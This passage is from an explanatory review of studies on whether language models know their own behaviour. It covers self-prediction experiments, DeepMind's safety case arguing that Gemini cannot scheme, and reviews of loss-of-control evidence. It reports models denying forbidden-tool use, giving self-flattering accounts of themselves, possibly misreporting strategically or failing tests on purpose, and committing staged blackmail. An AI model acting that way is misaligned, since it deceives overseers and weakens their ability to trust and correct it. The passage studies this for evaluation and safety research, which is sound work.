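*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers a partial answer. It argues that people may still credit a model with an ability after a failure if a plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than the ability's absence does. For example, a model asked to count the letters in "strawberry" may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so never directly process the separate letters. That is a good explanation partly because someone can test it, unlike "something in the prompt must have confused it". If the tokens are the problem, the model should do better when given the word one letter at a time.

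Blandfort and Pawar list eight places where a self-prediction can fail, including the researcher's question, the model's reading of it, the model's access to the relevant fact about itself, its report and the scoring of its behavior. They compared this list with how four other fields classify such errors. Survey research supplied one kind of error they had missed, in which someone retrieves the right evidence but weighs it badly, and it fit into a place already on the list. They then worked out which places each of their experiments addresses. They think the list of places is complete if their assumptions hold, which would leave a tester only eight places to check. They leave the list of causes within each place open and recommend keeping a category for "other".

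She can therefore write down the excuses, the checks and the stopping point before she runs the final test. The thresholds in this plan are examples.

| Excuse | Check | She rejects the excuse if |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Count refusals and questions separately | They make up at most 5% of replies |
| The rule or the output is too hard | Supplied-fact control and world-fact control | Hits reach 90% and false alarms stay below 5% in both |
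| The wording misleads it | Three wordings that share little except the fact | d′ is close to zero under each |
| It has too little room to reason | Let it reason | d′ is still close to zero |
| It doesn't see that the fact matters | Examples from other self-facts | d′ is still close to zero |

The model from the 200 trials would fail at the second row, because its hit rate was only 62% when the prompt supplied the fact. The tester would have to find an easier output than French before treating a failure as evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge.

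She also has to define "close to zero" with a number. For example, she might require the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval for d′ to be below 0.5. If the model answers in French on about 5% of both kinds of item and can't tell them apart, she needs roughly 220 items of each kind for an 80% chance of meeting that requirement. The 50 final items from the earlier split would be far too few. NAAIMES calls this kind of advance planning preregistration and counts it as good practice. It defines preregistration as evaluators writing, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model.

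If the model passes the controls and d′ stays close to zero in every other row, she stops and reports that the model didn't show the fact under the conditions she listed. Anyone who proposes another excuse for the failure has to name a condition under which the model would succeed and test it on new items. Until they do, her result stands. She also has to use new items to test any wording she adds after seeing the failures.

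Blandfort and Pawar followed a similar plan. Before they scored the final test items, they fixed their main claims, the margins for accepting them and what they would fall back on. They separately reported three results that didn't come out as specified. They also warn that the same replies can come from a model that makes up an answer, one that sincerely repeats a secondhand description of itself or one that consistently misreports what it knows. The tester can't distinguish these cases by wording her plan differently, so she should add "unresolved" to the possible outcomes before she starts.

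## Has any study shown that self-knowledge is absent?

The strength of a claim that models lack self-knowledge depends on the study's controls. Ackerman's game gave one well-controlled negative result, for models that answered without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar used many more controls to test whether models can predict their own behavior, and found little evidence that a model's predictions were specific to that model. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't scheme against its developer, partly because the model had failed tests of self-knowledge.

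### Predicting one's own behavior

Blandfort and Pawar chose nine evaluations that measure how often a model behaves in a particular way. In one, the model answers exam questions, and after each correct answer a user insists that a different option is right. The researchers record how often the model gives in for each exam subject, and also ask it how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in that situation. The other evaluations cover exam accuracy, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, demographic bias in decisions such as loans, using forbidden tools under pressure, breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer, passing that customer to a human, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail in staged scenarios.

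The study tested twelve model entries from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested once without reasoning and once with a little reasoning.

The score was the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line. A model could therefore predict rates that were too high or too low overall and still score well, as long as it predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often.

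| Who predicts, and from what | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model about itself, after seeing its own rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, after seeing the same rates | +0.28 |
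| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, after seeing the exact items (average answer) | +0.35 |
| Nobody: the average measured behavior of other models | +0.53 |

Giving the models information helped them, but asking them about themselves did not. When a model and an outside model both read the first model's record, the outside model did better. Asking about AI agents in general worked slightly better than asking about the model itself, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

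The +0.35 overstates how well other models do, because averaging many answers cancels some of their individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this by comparing models one at a time. Item-by-item predictions correlated at +0.27 with the predicting model's own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior. In a smaller test, six models predicted a named model's exam accuracy by subject. Llama 3.3's predictions about itself correlated with its real results at only +0.07, while the other five models' predictions about Llama correlated at +0.29 to +0.50.

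### A check for each point of failure

An appendix matches the eight places where a self-prediction can go wrong to the study's controls.

| What could go wrong | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking or training changes the behavior | Measure behavior again after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning did change it |
| The question is too vague | Show the exact test items | Predictions improve, but no more for the model itself than for AI agents in general |
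| The model reads the question differently each time | Compare two halves of its repeated answers | Reliability of 0.8 to 0.95 |
| The model can't get at the fact | Compare its answers with other models' behavior | They fit other models almost as well |
| The model withholds or distorts the fact | Deniable questions, slang, forced choices | Some denial, but little hidden self-knowledge |
| The researchers draw the wrong inference or pick favorable settings | Fix the settings before scoring the final items | The main result held |
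| Something else drives the behavior, such as recognizing a test | No check for recognizing a test | Unresolved |
| The measurements of behavior are too rough | Noise ceilings | Unmeasurable cases left out |

A noise ceiling is the highest correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach, given random error in the measured behavior. Suppose a model gives in 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between subjects, and the researchers measure each subject on 20 questions. Chance adds an error of about 10 points to each measured rate. The reliability of the measurements is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, here about 0.71, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.84. A correlation of +0.24 would be 29% of that ceiling. In the study, predictions from the exact items reached a median of 27% of the noise ceiling.

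Blandfort and Pawar dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because no prediction could have scored well on them. In six, the measurements were too noisy. In the other nine, the model never showed the behavior being tested, so there were no differences to predict. Dropping them is reasonable for a correlation, but it means that a model that correctly says it would never blackmail anyone isn't counted as a success.

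A low score also means little if the models all behave alike, because then there is nothing about the individual model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's behavior is its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

The share is 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, since models mostly do badly on the same subjects, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules.

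The airline evaluation compares only seven situations per model, so a single correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The demographic bias evaluation is a better test of self-knowledge because it has 33 comparisons per model and a share of about 0.76. In that evaluation, the models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at +0.26, and so did their predictions about AI agents in general.

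### Could the models know more than they admit?

The models did deny some of their behavior. On the evaluation with forbidden tools, every model predicted a rate of zero for itself, which was 42 points too low on average. Some denials got worse when the prompt explained exactly how the researchers measured the behavior. One Gemini model, asked how often it would choose a wrong exam answer for extra points, predicted 75% on average from a vague description and 0% once the prompt spelled out the behavior.

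Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways of making it easier for a model to admit to a behavior. One was the list experiment, a technique from opinion surveys in which the model sees a list of behaviors and gives only the number it would do. If its average count is 1.8 for a list of harmless behaviors and 2.1 when the researchers add "give in to a user who is wrong", it has indirectly reported giving in 30% of the time. Across four evaluations, the rates estimated this way had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behavior (95% interval −0.09 to +0.10).

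Llama 4 Maverick stopped denying that it would use forbidden tools when the prompt was in slang and added that models do this all the time. Its predictions then correlated with its behavior at about +0.47. The other models responded to the same prompt with flat denials or noise, and anonymity didn't help any of them.

Changing the answer format had a larger effect. When the model only had to choose which of two situations it would be more likely to act in, the average correlation rose from +0.04 to +0.22, even though the model had no information about the test items. This fits the evidence that a demanding format hides what a model can do. But Blandfort and Pawar list no version of the forced choice that asks about AI agents in general, so the gain may come from general knowledge about AI rather than self-knowledge.

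The evaluation in which users push back is a clearer case of distortion. Some models consistently rated themselves firm in exactly the subjects where they gave in. When the researchers learned the direction of this error from other subjects and reversed it, the correlation on one kind of question rose from +0.23 to +0.35. Reliably backwards answers still contain information, and the appendix classifies the error as a fault in reporting, not a lack of access. This evaluation was an exception, though, as the same correction lowered most methods' scores when applied to every evaluation.

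### The question about AI agents in general

A defender of the models could say that a model might answer the question about AI agents in general by considering what it would do itself. It would then score equally well on the two questions even if it knew itself perfectly.

To test this, Blandfort and Pawar removed "you" from the prompts' description of the situation, which gives the model less reason to imagine itself there. With the exact items shown, the correlations were +0.37 for the question about the model and +0.38 for the question about a typical assistant. The comparison between models is stronger evidence. A model that drew on self-knowledge for both questions should predict its own behavior much better than other models' behavior, but the advantage was only 0.02.

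In one early test, models' predictions contained some information about the models making them. Six models saw exam questions and predicted how a named model would do on them, and their predictions fit their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question probably starts the same processing as answering it. Blandfort and Pawar call this information privileged but don't count it as reported self-knowledge, since it appears just as much when the question is about another model. The apparent self-advantage on this evaluation also nearly vanished on the final items.

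After removing everything that other models' average behavior could predict, the study still found a correlation of +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20) between the model's behavior and the predictions made from the exact items. This might be a little self-knowledge, or it might come from a careful reading of the items that picks up details the average doesn't reflect.

### A flattering bias

Asking about "you" did change the level of the predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general from a description alone, and 9 points lower when they saw the items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the prediction, so the models weren't simply giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them.

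A model's more flattering prediction can be the more accurate one. When models working from a description predicted how often they would choose wrong answers that earn more points, their predictions for themselves were 2 percentage points too low on average, while their predictions for AI agents in general were 31 percentage points too high. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so they call it exploratory evidence of the self-favoring bias. When a model tells a tester "I would never do that," its answer leans in its own favor, and asking the same question about a typical AI agent can show roughly by how much.

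### Training that changes the behavior

Like Binder and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar tried to train self-knowledge into models. They measured how much more readily each of four models endorsed a behavior when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". They then fine-tuned each model on records of its own answers. All four became much better at predicting this tendency, but the fine-tuning also changed the tendency, by about 27 points for Llama 3.3 and 5 points for Gemma 4. A model can therefore learn an accurate description of how it behaved before the fine-tuning.

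Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On the demographic bias evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's self-predictions and its behavior rose by 0.41 after training. But the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because training made Gemma more typical. Only the remaining 0.29 could be a gain in self-knowledge.

Training Llama to predict features of its next reply raised its accuracy on that task from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-reports about behavior across situations hardly changed, with a correlation of +0.19 compared with +0.18. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the model's activations already contain a feature of the next reply as it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect that feature to an answer, whereas a rate across many situations may not be represented in any single forward pass. Training a probe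 to read such rates from the activations would test their hypothesis.

If they are right, it is harder for a model to know the rate at which it gives in to users than to know its developer's name, which it can learn from text. Failing to predict that rate would then be no evidence about whether it knows the name.

### What the result supports

On the five evaluations that don't involve long interactions, the model saw exactly the material on which the researchers had measured it, so vague questions and misunderstandings can't explain its poor predictions. Blandfort and Pawar say that either the model couldn't access the fact about its behavior, or it had the fact and didn't report it accurately. Their tests with slang and deniable questions make the second explanation less likely, but they say they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. At one point they diagnose deployed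 models as lacking self-knowledge, but their evidence better supports the claim in their abstract, that what models say about their own behavior mostly describes AI assistants in general.

These experiments all test whether a model can predict its behavior in words. The researchers measured behavior only to check the predictions, and no model had to use its prediction to choose an action. Measured behavior is an unusually good standard for checking verbal predictions, but a model could fail this test and still pass a behavioral one. For instance, it could hand over questions it would probably get wrong, as some models did to a limited degree in Ackerman's Delegate Game.

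Blandfort and Pawar admit other limits. On the four evaluations with long interactions, the model saw only the opening state, so it may have failed to forecast how the exchange would unfold. They used public evaluations, which a model might recognize as tests and treat differently, and they allowed at most a little reasoning. The comparison between large and small models is also weak. The large models' self-reports were better by 0.02 on the four evaluations they shared, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a real improvement with scale is still possible.

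### Tests that Gemini failed

In DeepMind's argument, Mary Phuong and colleagues held that a model can't cause severe harm by scheming without at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. They cited Gemini's results on eleven tests as evidence that it lacked enough of this awareness.

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, nine of the eleven tests follow the same pattern. The model works as an agent on a Linux computer and can't finish its task unless it realizes that it has to change a configuration file. In the other two, it has to repair a broken tool or find information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests.

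Suppose an agent has to summarize a long document, but a setting in its own configuration cuts off everything after the first page. This invented example shows why the reviewers distinguish failing a task from lacking self-knowledge. One agent never suspects a limit and summarizes page one. Another realizes something is restricting its input, finds the right file, makes a typo in the new setting and gives up. Both fail, but only the first has shown a lack of awareness. The second agent's failure could come from poor persistence, weak tool use or poor problem solving.

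The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that current models don't reliably do what these tests require, but only weak support for the claim that the models lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use. DeepMind's account of situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to get something done, and seeking new information. The reviewers say the tests mostly measure one narrow way of using such facts. Each test also takes place in a single session, whereas a deployed model might learn about its situation from its prompt, stored memory or repeated interactions.

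A tester could separate some of these causes by telling the agent that a setting in its configuration is cutting the document short. If the agent still fails, its tools or persistence are at least part of the problem. If it now succeeds, the original failure is better evidence that it hadn't noticed the limit, though it might still know that it is a language model made by Google.

A model too clumsy to edit a configuration file is probably too clumsy to scheme, so the cause of its failures may not matter for the safety of that model in the tested setup. The cause does matter for later models, because developers are trying to make models more persistent and better with tools. If those weaknesses caused the failures, a successor could pass without becoming any more aware. The reviewers report that DeepMind expected its argument to cover immediate successors within four months, without tying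 that period to anything measurable.

The review's judgments are also open to question. To counter a developer's bias, the reviewers deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Two of them rated the evidence, and they found the exercise useful but the ratings not directly useful. The reviewers also object that Gemini might have failed on purpose. This is hard to rule out with more tests of the same kind, since a model able to hide its awareness could fail those too. They suggest that DeepMind could have examined the model's internal states and used techniques meant to bring out hidden abilities.

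### Counting failures as evidence against the ability

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI system escape human control. One of these properties is situational awareness, and they call the evidence that models have it "weakly implausible". The rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability that models have the property.

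Three of the authors scored each study separately, asking whether it measures what it claims to, whether it covers the whole property and whether its findings carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with any insufficient score counts as speculative. A study that passes with some cautions counts as weak evidence, and one that mostly satisfies all three questions counts as strong evidence. If the models didn't show the property, the study counts as evidence against the property.

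For situational awareness, the study with the best methods was negative. Two others were positive, but Uuk and colleagues think those results could come from memorized text instead of self-knowledge. Memorization is a good way for a model to know its developer's name, but it is a more serious objection if the question is whether the model can work out facts about its current situation.

Uuk and colleagues reach a weak verdict against situational awareness, while the external review's approach finds only weak support for its absence in the same evidence, because the two ask different questions. Uuk and colleagues compare the available studies and report which conclusion the better ones support, which helps a regulator decide where to look next. The external reviewers take one set of failures and ask what else could have caused it, which is more relevant to a tester who wants to know whether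 a particular model has a particular fact.

Uuk and colleagues selected studies partly for their influence, which they say probably favored striking positive findings. The evidence still leaned against situational awareness, which is a good reason to take the negative verdict seriously.

But stricter scoring of the studies changes the verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". No other property in the review is as sensitive to scoring. The external reviewers objected that such tests may measure persistence or tool use. Someone who accepts this objection would also give a failed test a lower score for measuring what it claims to measure. If that score fell to "insufficient", the study would become speculative and the case against situational awareness would be much weaker.

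### Old models and weak settings

Uuk and colleagues cover systems available up to mid-2025, which they describe as already a generation behind. Published tests in other fields have a similar problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 eligible papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to compare the models in those papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

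The median paper tested a model 10.45 index points behind the best one. This gap is about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it is growing by about 4 points a year. Its size is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text state when the researchers ran the tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the other dates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with a score on the index, the median gap is 3.52 points. The gap may be smaller there because researchers who report dates are more careful and also choose better models, or because the estimated dates for the other papers are too late.

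The settings used to test a model are a second problem. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models say whether reasoning was on or off, and only 2.2% of abstracts do. Yet about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" instead of the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small handicaps compound. If nine choices, such as using an older model or turning off tools or reasoning, each preserve 90% of performance, all nine together preserve 39%. Their calculation treats the handicaps as independent, which they admit is a simplification.

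The reasoning setting may matter most for a negative result about self-knowledge. An abstract that reported GPT-5's failure in Ackerman's apple scenario as "AI doesn't know what it doesn't know" would have been wrong about the same model with reasoning on. Blandfort and Pawar do much better because they list every model, its reasoning setting and the dates they queried it. They also found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its record with forbidden tools when reasoning was on but refused to answer it when reasoning was off.

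Gringras and Salahshoor didn't re-run any of the tests, and they warn that how far a tested model trails the best one doesn't show how wrong a study's conclusion is. If a negative test used an outdated model or left out a setting, that is a reason to repeat it, but a newer model with reasoning on and the right tools might still fail.
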